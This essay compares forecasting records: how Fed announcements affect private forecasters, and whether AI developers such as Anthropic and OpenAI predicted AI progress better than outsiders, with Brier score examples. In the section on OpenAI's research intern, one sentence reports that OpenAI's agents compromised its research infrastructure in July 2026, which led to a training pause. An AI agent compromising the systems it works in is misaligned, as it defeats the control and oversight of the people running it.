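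Economists call this method a high-frequency event study. Nakamura and Steinsson (2015), in an early draft of a paper they published in 2018, used a 30-minute window around each scheduled announcement. They assumed that any unexpected change in interest rates inside the window came from news about monetary policy. That assumption is much safer for half an hour than for a month, because over a month jobs figures and oil prices also move interest rates. *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication* (Acosta, Ajello and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public, regularly updated database of these market moves, so researchers who disagree can start from the same measurements.

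Unlike market prices, which change by the second, Blue Chip's forecasts change only once a month. To measure an announcement's effect on them, researchers usually have to compare the surveys before and after it and estimate how far forecasts moved for each point of surprise. Other news also comes out during that month, and much of the later argument is about its effect on forecasts.

### Forecasts that rise when interest rates do

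A surprise increase in interest rates should make forecasters expect slower growth, higher unemployment and, after a while, lower inflation. Several studies found the opposite for at least one of these. The Romers concluded in 2000 that private forecasters raised their inflation forecasts after the Fed tightened policy. Campbell and colleagues found no sign of this in inflation forecasts, but found that forecasters expected less unemployment after a tightening. Nakamura and Steinsson found that forecasters raised their growth forecasts, according to the literature review in Swanson, Wang and Wu's *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations* (2025).

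The information effect is one explanation. A forecaster who sees an unexpected rate increase may decide that the Fed has seen signs of a stronger economy. Suppose the higher rate alone would lower her growth forecast by 0.1 percentage points, but her inference about the economy raises it by 0.3. She would then expect 0.2 points more growth, even though the Fed raised rates to slow the economy. Friedrichs and Miller (2024) point out in *The Current Month Fed Information Effect* that a rate increase meant to slow inflation may also raise forecasts of inflation.

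Swanson and colleagues describe an early study that raised doubts about whether Fed statements move other people's forecasts. In 2004, Faust, Swanson and Wright reasoned that if Fed announcements contained news about the economy, forecasters would change their predictions of the next official figures for GDP, retail sales and consumer prices. The announcements had no significant effect on those predictions, although other news, such as the monthly jobs report, did. The study also attributed the Romers' inflation results entirely to Volcker's campaign against inflation in the early 1980s, though the Romers' own check without those years had suggested otherwise.

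### Reacting to the same news

Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, argued that researchers had misread the monthly surveys. Suppose Blue Chip surveys its panel on June 1, a strong jobs report comes out on June 5, and the Fed raises rates by more than expected on June 15. A researcher comparing the June and July surveys would see growth forecasts rise along with a surprise rate increase, but the jobs report may have caused both.

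The "Fed response to news" explanation works only if traders underestimate how strongly the Fed reacts to economic news. Otherwise, they should already have allowed for the jobs report, which was public ten days before the Fed met, and the Fed's response shouldn't have surprised them. It is plausible that traders do underestimate the Fed's reaction, because research by Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam found that forecasters changed their idea of the Fed's usual policy after its surprises, which suggests that they hadn't fully understood it before.

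When Bauer and Swanson added public economic news to the earlier regressions, the news accounted for the puzzling results. They also surveyed the Blue Chip forecasters and examined how financial markets reacted to Fed announcements. They concluded that the information effect played little role, if any.

In *Monetary policy surprises with imperfect information*, Jarociński and Karadi (2026) reply that both explanations can be true at once. In their model, the Fed's interest rate depends on how strong it thinks the economy is, and traders try to guess the rate. Let G be the Fed's estimate of how far output is above normal and g the traders' estimate. Let k be how strongly the Fed responds and j how strongly traders think it responds. Finally, e is a temporary departure from the Fed's usual policy. The Fed sets the rate at kG + e, traders expect jg, and the difference between the two is

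surprise = k(G − g) + (k − j)g + e

Suppose the Fed estimates that output is 0.8 percent above normal, and traders estimate 0.6 percent. The Fed raises its interest rate by 0.5 points for each percent that output is above normal, but traders think it raises the rate by 0.4. If the Fed also adds 0.09 points through a true change in policy, the rate is 0.25 points higher than traders expected. Of this surprise, 0.10 points come from the Fed's different view of the economy, and only this part is an information effect. Another 0.06 come from the traders' misjudgment of how the Fed responds, and 0.09 from the change in policy.

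To separate these parts in real data, Jarociński and Karadi compare how stock prices and interest rates move within a 30-minute window. If the Fed reveals that the economy is strong, both tend to rise. If it is simply tougher than traders expected, interest rates rise and stocks fall. Recent public news can then help predict the traders' misjudgment, but not a true change in policy. They found information effects in both daily and monthly data. The Fed's response to news mattered in daily data but had little detectable effect in monthly data.

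Stocks and interest rates can also rise together for other reasons, such as investors becoming more willing to take risks. Cieslak and Schrimpf allowed for this in 2019. According to Swanson and colleagues, they found that information played a fairly small role in the Fed's rate announcements and a larger one in its minutes and the chair's speeches. Jarociński and Karadi likewise found that events outside the committee's meetings often reveal new information. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from researchers studying different events.

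### Forecasts that change every day

Swanson and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing month by using daily forecasts from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract on consumer prices rising more than 0.3 percent in a month costs 40 cents, traders put the chance at about 40 percent. Combining contracts at several thresholds gives an average forecast, and these forecasts were generally about as accurate as those from Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, or more accurate.

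On June 15, 2022, the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.75 percentage points, its largest increase since 1994, and Kalshi traders cut their forecast of third-quarter growth. Swanson and colleagues found that this was typical. Using trades from July 2021 to January 2025, they found little or no information effect, in which a rate increase raises growth forecasts because people infer that the Fed expects a stronger economy. But forecast changes over a whole day can also reflect other news, and the sample has only 15 recent quarterly GDP releases.

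Friedrichs and Miller also used daily data but did find an information effect, in forecasts of inflation for the current month. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how a group changes around an event with how a comparison group does. Current-month inflation is a useful test because a rate increase can hardly affect prices within weeks, so forecasters who raise their inflation forecasts after one have probably learned something from it, or think they have. The result doesn't show whether they also change their forecasts for next year.

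The effect may also have faded. In 2020, Hoesch and colleagues wrote that they found no evidence of it in recent years once they allowed for changes over time. In the version published in 2023, they described the recent evidence as "substantially weaker." A VoxEU column about their work connects the change with the Fed's decision to talk explicitly about its future policy. Outsiders have less to infer from the Fed's decisions once it explains them. Swanson and colleagues describe similar findings by Lunsford, who saw an information effect from February 2000 to August 2003, when the Fed began giving guidance about future rates, but not from then until May 2006.

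More independent tests would help, because Eric Swanson co-wrote the 2004 study, the 2023 paper with Bauer and the Kalshi paper, and Jarociński and Karadi are defending an approach they published in 2020. On present evidence, forecasters probably learn little about the economy from an unexpected rate decision now, though there is a better case that they learn from the Fed's words.

*Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* (Jacobs, 2026) finds that the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate are the two most important pieces of news for forecasters' short-term forecasts, and that the bill rate matters more for their inflation forecasts. The bill rate closely follows the Fed's rate, but it also responds to the same economic news that forecasters read, so the finding is consistent with forecasters reacting either to the Fed or to that news.

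### What forecasters read, and what it does to their forecasts

In *Fed Communication and Market Attention* (2026), Daniel Milo, a researcher at New York University, studied what forecasters write as well as the numbers they publish. He collected more than 300,000 reports written over 26 years by 26 forecasting teams, most of which work for investment banks and advise large investors. He used large language models to extract more than 400,000 forecasts of the Fed's interest rate, growth, inflation and Treasury yields, along with 40,000 predictions of what the Fed would say.

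To measure attention to the Fed, Milo classified more than 2.4 million paragraphs and calculated the share of each team's research that analyzes the Fed or was explicitly prompted by it. The share averages 25 percent, and it rises from about 20 percent to about 40 percent as a Fed meeting approaches because forecasters write more about the Fed and less about the economy. The Fed also influences their choice of topics, since they turn to those the committee emphasizes in its minutes.

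In theory, more communication from the Fed could have led forecasters to do either more or less research of their own, and Milo's evidence favors less. Suppose a forecaster works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them trying to guess the Fed's next move. If the Fed announces its plans clearly, she may need only 5 hours for this and can spend the other 5 studying the economy. But if the Fed publishes long documents that are worth reading closely, she may spend 16 hours on them, which leaves 24 for everything else instead of 30.

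He compared forecasters who made predictions on the same date, so they all faced the same economic conditions. The table shows how forecast errors differed when a team devoted 15 percentage points (one standard deviation) more of its research to the Fed.

| Forecast | Difference in typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fed's interest rate, next three quarters | −0.021 |
| GDP growth | +0.050 |
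| Quarterly inflation, at an annual rate | +0.140 |

Teams that paid more attention to the Fed forecast its interest rate more accurately, but they forecast the economy and Treasury yields less accurately, especially yields on medium-term bonds. The differences were small, and the improvement in interest rate forecasts was tiny.

Other research also finds that Fed communication helps people predict interest rates. Ferreira (2024) added the committee's statements and minutes to a statistical model and got better forecasts of the Fed's rate, although adding speeches by individual officials reversed the gain. *Anchored to the Dot Plot* found that officials' published rate projections beat consensus surveys and several market-based forecasts at many horizons. But the Fed updates these projections only once a quarter, and forecasters may keep relying on them after they are out of date.

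It is less certain that attention to the Fed *causes* worse economic forecasts. Milo found no significant link between this attention and forecasters' confidence in their economic forecasts, which rules out one alternative explanation. But a team may write more about the Fed when it has little of its own to say about the economy, which would produce the same pattern. The study is also a draft from November 2026 that Milo updates often, so the numbers may change.

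Milo also found that Fed communications pull forecasters' views of the economy toward the Fed's own. He attributes this to forecasters concentrating on the information the Fed emphasizes as they work through its statements, not to the Fed's superior knowledge. This resembles the heavy weight on public signals in Morris and Shin's model, and it can happen even if the Fed knows nothing that outsiders don't. If the Fed's view were much better than the forecasters', the teams that studied it most should have forecast the economy better.

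The Fed's authority may matter more than what it says. *Authority, Attention, and the Origins of Monetary Policy Surprises*, a Banque de France working paper, studies communications by Fed board members since 1961. Speeches by members other than the chair got little attention, but their tone helped predict errors in interest-rate forecasts. When a member became chair, their remarks got more attention and no longer helped predict the errors, presumably because markets had already taken the remarks into account.

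### Accuracy contests between forecasters who read each other

Copying makes it hard to interpret comparisons of the Fed staff's forecasts with private ones. Suppose the staff's forecasts have a mean squared error of 1, outsiders' own forecasts have a mean squared error of 2, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. Outsiders then see the staff forecast and blend it with their own before they publish. A researcher compares the staff's forecasts with the published ones and calculates the best weight to give the staff's, using the same formula as the earlier accuracy studies.

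| Weight outsiders give the staff forecast | Outsiders' mean squared error | Staff's mean squared error | Researcher's best weight on the staff forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One-third | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two-thirds | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |

Outsiders who give the staff forecast a weight of one-third are as accurate as the staff. With a weight of two-thirds, which is the best weight, they are much more accurate, and the researcher will conclude that the staff forecast adds nothing. But the staff know the same amount in every row, and in the last row most of the outsiders' forecast comes from the staff.

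Outsiders can't copy the staff forecast while it is still secret, but they can pick up parts of it from policymakers' projections and the minutes. Private forecasts may also influence the staff's, since Fed economists can read them. Copying in either direction could help explain why the staff's errors and Blue Chip's are so closely correlated, but the reason could also be that the same events surprised both.

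Milo's results suggest that outsiders did not catch up with the Fed on inflation by copying it, because the teams that paid most attention to the Fed did worse. Copying may even have held them back. It can especially hurt a consensus forecast, which is more accurate when individual errors cancel out. If 26 equally accurate teams have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the mean squared error of their average forecast is 52 percent of a single team's. If copying raises the correlation to 0.8, that rises to 81 percent, even if no individual team has become less accurate.

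When Blue Chip and Fed staff forecasts are equally accurate, outsiders may know as much as the Fed, they may have learned what they know from it, or they might have beaten it if they had paid it less attention. Comparing the staff forecasts with those of the teams that wrote least about the Fed could tell us more. Milo's data would allow this comparison for the years in which the staff forecasts are public.

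### From forecasts to prices

Even when forecasters follow the Fed, inflation changes only if firms and workers respond too. Suppose that raising the Fed's forecast by one point raised private forecasts by 0.3 points, and that firms raised their prices by 0.2 percent for each point in private forecasts. Raising the Fed's forecast by one point would then raise prices by only 0.06 percent through this route. Research on forecasters can help estimate how much private forecasts respond to the Fed, but not how much firms respond to private forecasts.

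Tracking inflation after Fed announcements doesn't solve the problem either. Jarociński and Karadi describe an information shock as a real change in the economy combined with the Fed communication that reveals it, which markets receive as a single piece of news. If the Fed reveals that consumers are spending heavily and inflation rises six months later, most of the increase might have happened without the announcement. The Fed also publishes its projections alongside its interest-rate decision, so their effects are hard to separate even in a 30-minute window.

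Acosta (2021) comes closest to isolating the effect of publishing a forecast. Acosta treats providing information as a policy of its own, while most researchers treat the information in Fed announcements as an obstacle to measuring monetary policy. The paper estimates the effects of this information on the economy separately from those of statements about future interest rates. But the estimates cover everything the Fed reveals about the economy, so they don't show what would happen if it published a higher inflation forecast while the economy and the Fed's plans for interest rates stayed the same.

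An accidental error in a projection would come closer to a clean test. If a data mistake led officials to publish an inflation forecast 0.3 points too high, and the pass-through was 0.2, the mistake would add 0.06 points to inflation. But forecasters typically miss inflation by about 1.3 points, so researchers would need nearly 2,000 such mistakes before the average effect was two standard errors from zero. Comparing firms that follow the Fed's projections with firms that don't would be more practical, although it would miss effects that reach both groups, such as higher prices from a shared supplier.

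## Have AI developers predicted AI progress better than outsiders?

There isn't enough evidence to say that AI developers forecast AI progress better than outsiders. Economists have hundreds of Fed staff forecasts to check, but AI developers have published only a handful of dated predictions, most without probabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted too early a date for AI writing 90 percent of code. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will probably be wrong too, though several months remain. OpenAI reported reaching a research goal on time, but it set the goal, worked toward it and judged the result itself. Outsiders have also been badly wrong, sometimes overestimating progress and sometimes underestimating it.

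### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many forecasts. Someone who always says 50 percent averages 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by doing the same.

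Suppose an event has a true chance of p and the forecaster says q. The average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the score is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who wants a good (low) score should therefore report the probability she believes. But this reasoning depends on p staying the same whatever she does. A company that predicts a product by September, and moves staff onto the project until it is ready, can earn an excellent score without foresight.

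### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, while the White House was collecting ideas for a national plan on AI, Anthropic announced its recommendations on its website and wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person would, and work on complex tasks alone for days or weeks. In the document it sent to the government, Anthropic (2025) was more cautious, writing that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." This wording presents their arrival as a possibility and includes all of 2027.

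Neither version includes a probability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined the forecast in November 2025. He assumed Anthropic meant about 50 percent, though he thought some of its wording fit a figure closer to 25 percent. His own estimate was 6 percent.

| Forecast | Brier score if powerful AI doesn't arrive | Brier score if it does |
|---|---|---|
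| Anthropic, read as 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, read as 25% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Greenblatt, 6% | 0.004 | 0.88 |

If Anthropic meant 50 percent, Greenblatt's forecast is better as long as the true chance is below 28 percent, halfway between the two forecasts. If powerful AI didn't arrive on schedule, someone who initially trusted both forecasts equally should put only about 65 percent on Greenblatt's, because an event with a 50 percent chance fails to happen half the time. If it did arrive on schedule, they should put 89 percent on Anthropic's.

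Anthropic's description was too loose to score, so Greenblatt turned it into three abilities:

- AI can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would.
- In most scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the research at a given company that doesn't require being there in person.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

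He would call the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of these.

#### Checkpoints along the way

Greenblatt also wanted earlier evidence, so he worked out how fast AI would have to improve in 2026 for Anthropic to be right. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, and compressed its schedule so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. Anthropic had published no checkpoints of its own, so the schedule is his guess at what the company expected.

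| Date | Speedup for the company's research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day of human work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Virtually all |
| Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 | 1.75 times | Nearly a day |

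In the spring, AI progress was close to Anthropic's implied schedule and far ahead of Greenblatt's. The research organization METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, in hours of expert human work. Greenblatt had expected that figure to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he halved it to allow for the messier work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring, could already complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours.

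The speedup is much harder to measure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain. METR (2026) modeled a scenario in which researchers need both code and other work and can't easily replace one with the other. In that scenario, an eightfold rise in code would mean that writing code had become at least 23 times faster, but that researchers were only 2.75 times more productive overall. The 2.75 figure is close to the June checkpoint, but it comes from only one modeled scenario and covers researchers, while Greenblatt's schedule is about engineering.

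Greenblatt then published a correction in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026. He wrote that he had underestimated how well AI could do software jobs whose results are easy to check. He had expected AI to handle jobs of this kind about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the real figure looked more like 20 times. Claude had by then written a C compiler almost entirely on its own, the kind of task his timeline for Anthropic had placed in October or November. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent.

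#### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

The schedule called for a huge acceleration after the spring, and there is little public sign of one. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, and in early July Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put the best models at 12 to 24 hours, though METR no longer had tasks long enough to measure them properly. He also warned that a 50 percent success rate doesn't mean an even chance on every task. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with that rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so a company couldn't replace its engineers with it.

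The best evidence for Anthropic's forecast comes from mathematics, where part of it has come true early. Amodei's definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of how points, lines and other shapes can be arranged. Wiblin counts the result among the year's main evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive.

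The best evidence against Anthropic's forecasts comes from less structured work. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI systems ran simulated vending machines, organized live events, and managed a real café and shop, where they dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that models still struggle to run a business. He points out that even in software, METR compares AI with people who are new to the code, and an employee who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time.

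The difference probably has to do with how easily the work can be checked. Wiblin explains that companies can train a model repeatedly on problems whose answers a computer can verify, and proofs are among the easiest work to verify. Managing a shop is much harder to check. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. AI research needs that judgment, so the first of Greenblatt's three abilities still seems some way off.

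On this evidence, Greenblatt was too pessimistic about 2026 but will probably have the better Brier score in 2027. Amodei's expectations also seem to have moved. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the pattern by which more computing power yields more capable models, continued "for only a year or two longer." That conditional forecast points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

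Several things could still change the verdict before July. AI companies have stronger unreleased models, and one of these might meet the first criterion before outsiders can test it. Greenblatt expects strong public evidence to follow soon after, but it may not arrive by his deadline. His rule also doesn't cover the case where AI meets one of the three criteria and misses the other two. And Anthropic could point to the document it sent to the government, whose wording gives the company until the end of 2027.

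### Ninety percent of code

Amodei made a more specific prediction in a March 2025 interview. He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months (June to September 2025), and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it.

Whether the prediction came true depends heavily on whose code he meant. Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* in October 2025, a month after the deadline. His figures are estimates because he relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

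| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in October 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Well below Anthropic's | Clearly wrong |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | Wrong |
| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Right |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than 50% | Arguably right |

Greenblatt inferred from the three-to-six-month range that Amodei thought the prediction had about a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor, if the prediction was about all merged code at Anthropic, and 0.12 if it was about a few teams. The ordinary meaning is closer to all merged code.

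Amodei didn't clearly concede that his prediction was wrong. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, which left open whether the prediction had come true. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Several news articles reported the first statement without the qualification.

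In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. If the figure was between 80 and 90 percent, Amodei's prediction still hadn't come true 14 months after he made it. In that case, Greenblatt was probably a little too optimistic too, because in October he expected AI to reach 90 percent between nine and 15 months after the prediction.

Still, Amodei was much closer than someone who expected little to change. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. He correctly predicted that it would soon rise steeply, but he got the date wrong.

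Outsiders wouldn't have learned much about AI progress even from a correct prediction of AI's share of code. In fall 2025, Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude made them only 20 to 40 percent faster, although it was writing perhaps half of the merged code. With AI, people can easily produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, so AI's share of code can rise much faster than anyone's useful output.

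### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called these internal goals and said the company might be quite wrong about the dates. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Altman also described the goals as the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research program.

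By March 2026, OpenAI had roughly defined the intern as able to handle tasks that take a person a few days, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). The article described the automated researcher as the company's "North Star" for the next few years.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This matches the March description, so OpenAI didn't adopt an easier definition after seeing the results.

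But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, how much help people may give it, or who picks the tasks. A system that completes one in ten several-day tasks would arguably qualify, and so would one that completes nine in ten.

OpenAI's published measurements mostly cover how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of research output, but the figure measures how long agents ran, and some of that time presumably produced nothing useful.

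The evidence on whether agents can do an intern's job is weaker. OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and excluded uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easy and hard tasks. But over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did hardly any high-level planning.

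None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because human interns also need help and the definition allows for human direction. But it does weigh against Anthropic's forecast, because under Greenblatt's schedule AI should by then have been completing most tasks that take engineers many months.

OpenAI's announcement is better understood as a target that the company met, by its own account, than as a forecast that came true. OpenAI controlled the project's staffing and computing power, and it could also slow the work down. In July 2026 it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. If the pause had been longer, OpenAI might have missed the September date without being any worse at forecasting.

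That makes the Brier score hard to interpret here. OpenAI's score is 0.16 if "plausible" meant 60 percent and 0.01 if it meant 90 percent. Either score would reflect both the company's judgment about the technology and its effort. An outsider who gave the intern a 30 percent chance might have understood the technology just as well but underestimated how much OpenAI would spend on it.

The nearest outside forecast came from Greenblatt, who expected in November 2025 that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a research engineer a full working day. About half a year before that date, OpenAI reported that AI was doing tasks of several days. But Greenblatt meant tasks picked at random and done without help, while OpenAI meant well-defined tasks done under supervision, so both could be right.

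OpenAI's goal for March 2028 will be even harder to judge. Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision. A system could meet that description and fall well short of full automation. Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent. If OpenAI doesn't publish a test before the deadline, it will again be judging its own success by a loose definition.

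### How outsiders have done

#### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 interested outsiders, and the research group Epoch AI analyzed their accuracy. Most of the forecasters had worked in AI or studied it, usually for five years or less. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was unusually bullish.

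| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
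| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were impressive. Two of the five were almost exactly right, even though the scores on all five had to rise a long way. The forecasters overestimated progress at fixing bugs and underestimated progress at hacking by 20 points. They greatly underestimated revenue. Many expected it to double or triple, and the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, that growth would have given at most $19 billion.

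They did worse at forecasting risk. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' danger in several areas. The median estimate was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent each time. But there were only three questions, and respondents were predicting what OpenAI would announce as well as what its models could do.

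#### Experts and superforecasters

Experts with no particular enthusiasm for fast AI progress have often underestimated its speed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, they gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Among the few they expected to take longer were proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million award. The OpenAI model's result in geometry, which was easily important enough to publish, came less than three years after the survey.

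Some of the researchers' forecasts did not look slow at the time. They gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, the even-odds date for machines beating people at every task was 17 years away, but when they were given a year and asked for the probability, it was 34 years away. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the even-odds date was 2116. Because the expert consensus moves by decades with the wording, it is a weak benchmark for the developers.

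Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, have also made inaccurate predictions about AI. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which they and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

#### People who forecast AI for a living

Specialist forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, often within months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had models scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and they hadn't reached that by the end of the year. But progress in early 2026 was faster than the group expected. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for AI that can replace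 a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. Within weeks she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative. Wiblin spent the start of 2026 preparing a video on why experts had become more skeptical about rapid progress, but many of them had changed their minds by the time he published it.

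These outsiders overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in early 2026, so their errors don't all come from the same bias. Amodei's one settled prediction also overestimated progress, but it was about the share of code that AI writes, which nobody asked the outside panels to forecast. The dispute between Anthropic and Greenblatt is the only case described here in which a developer and an outsider made clear forecasts of the same thing for the same date.

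### What developers know that outsiders don't

Developers should have an information advantage, at least in forecasting the next few months. They use their models before releasing them, know how much computing power the next one will get, and can see whether their own staff are working faster. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

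Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is named for the size of the model's jump in capability. Anthropic had interviewed the researchers behind the advances, who confirmed that earlier AI models hadn't helped them much. The company called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It shared some of those details with outside reviewers. Greenblatt could only guess that Anthropic had scaled up an early stage of training. Anyone at Anthropic who knew about the training run could have seen months earlier that a large jump was likely.

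Even when companies publish inside information, outsiders often can't use it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the estimate is ambiguous. It could mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour on the clock. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, would expect AI to advance much sooner if he believed that. But an employee might have meant something much weaker, such as finishing a typical coding task four times faster.

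Amodei's prediction about code is the main evidence that inside information doesn't help much. Interpreted generously, it was a six-month forecast about his own company, of a quantity his staff could count. He had more information than any outsider and some control over the result, and he was still too early by at least eight months. If developers have an advantage in near-term forecasts, it should have shown up here. But Amodei may have made a casual guess without asking anyone for the numbers, in which case the company might still have an information advantage that he didn't use.

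A proper test of whether developers predict better than outsiders would need both to forecast many of the same events. Suppose developers correctly give each event in a set a 70 percent chance, while outsiders give each 50 percent. The developers' average Brier score would be 0.21 and the outsiders' 0.25, where lower is better. Because luck affects each score so much, it would take about 84 unrelated events for the difference to be two standard errors from zero. Developers have made far fewer public predictions than that.

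More evidence would be easiest to get on benchmark scores. If a developer's staff wrote down the scores they expected from models due in the next year, and the company released those forecasts afterward, researchers could compare them with surveys like the AI Digest's. They could then calculate how much weight the staff's forecasts deserve, as the Romers did for the Fed.

Such a test would still have to separate knowledge from influence, because a company can train its next model to do well on a benchmark. Asking one developer's staff about a rival's models would help. If OpenAI's researchers forecast Anthropic's models better than outsiders do, their advantage can't come from having built those models. If they are better only at forecasting their own models, they might know more about them, or they might be influencing the results by choosing what to work on.

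It would also matter whose forecasts a company released. Apolo's *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in May 2026 that there was at least a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement. Very few executives give a number like this. But in late 2025 Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic apart from Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI as early as the company officially forecast. If anyone collected its employees' forecasts, they might differ considerably from those it publishes.

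## Do AI developers shade their public predictions?

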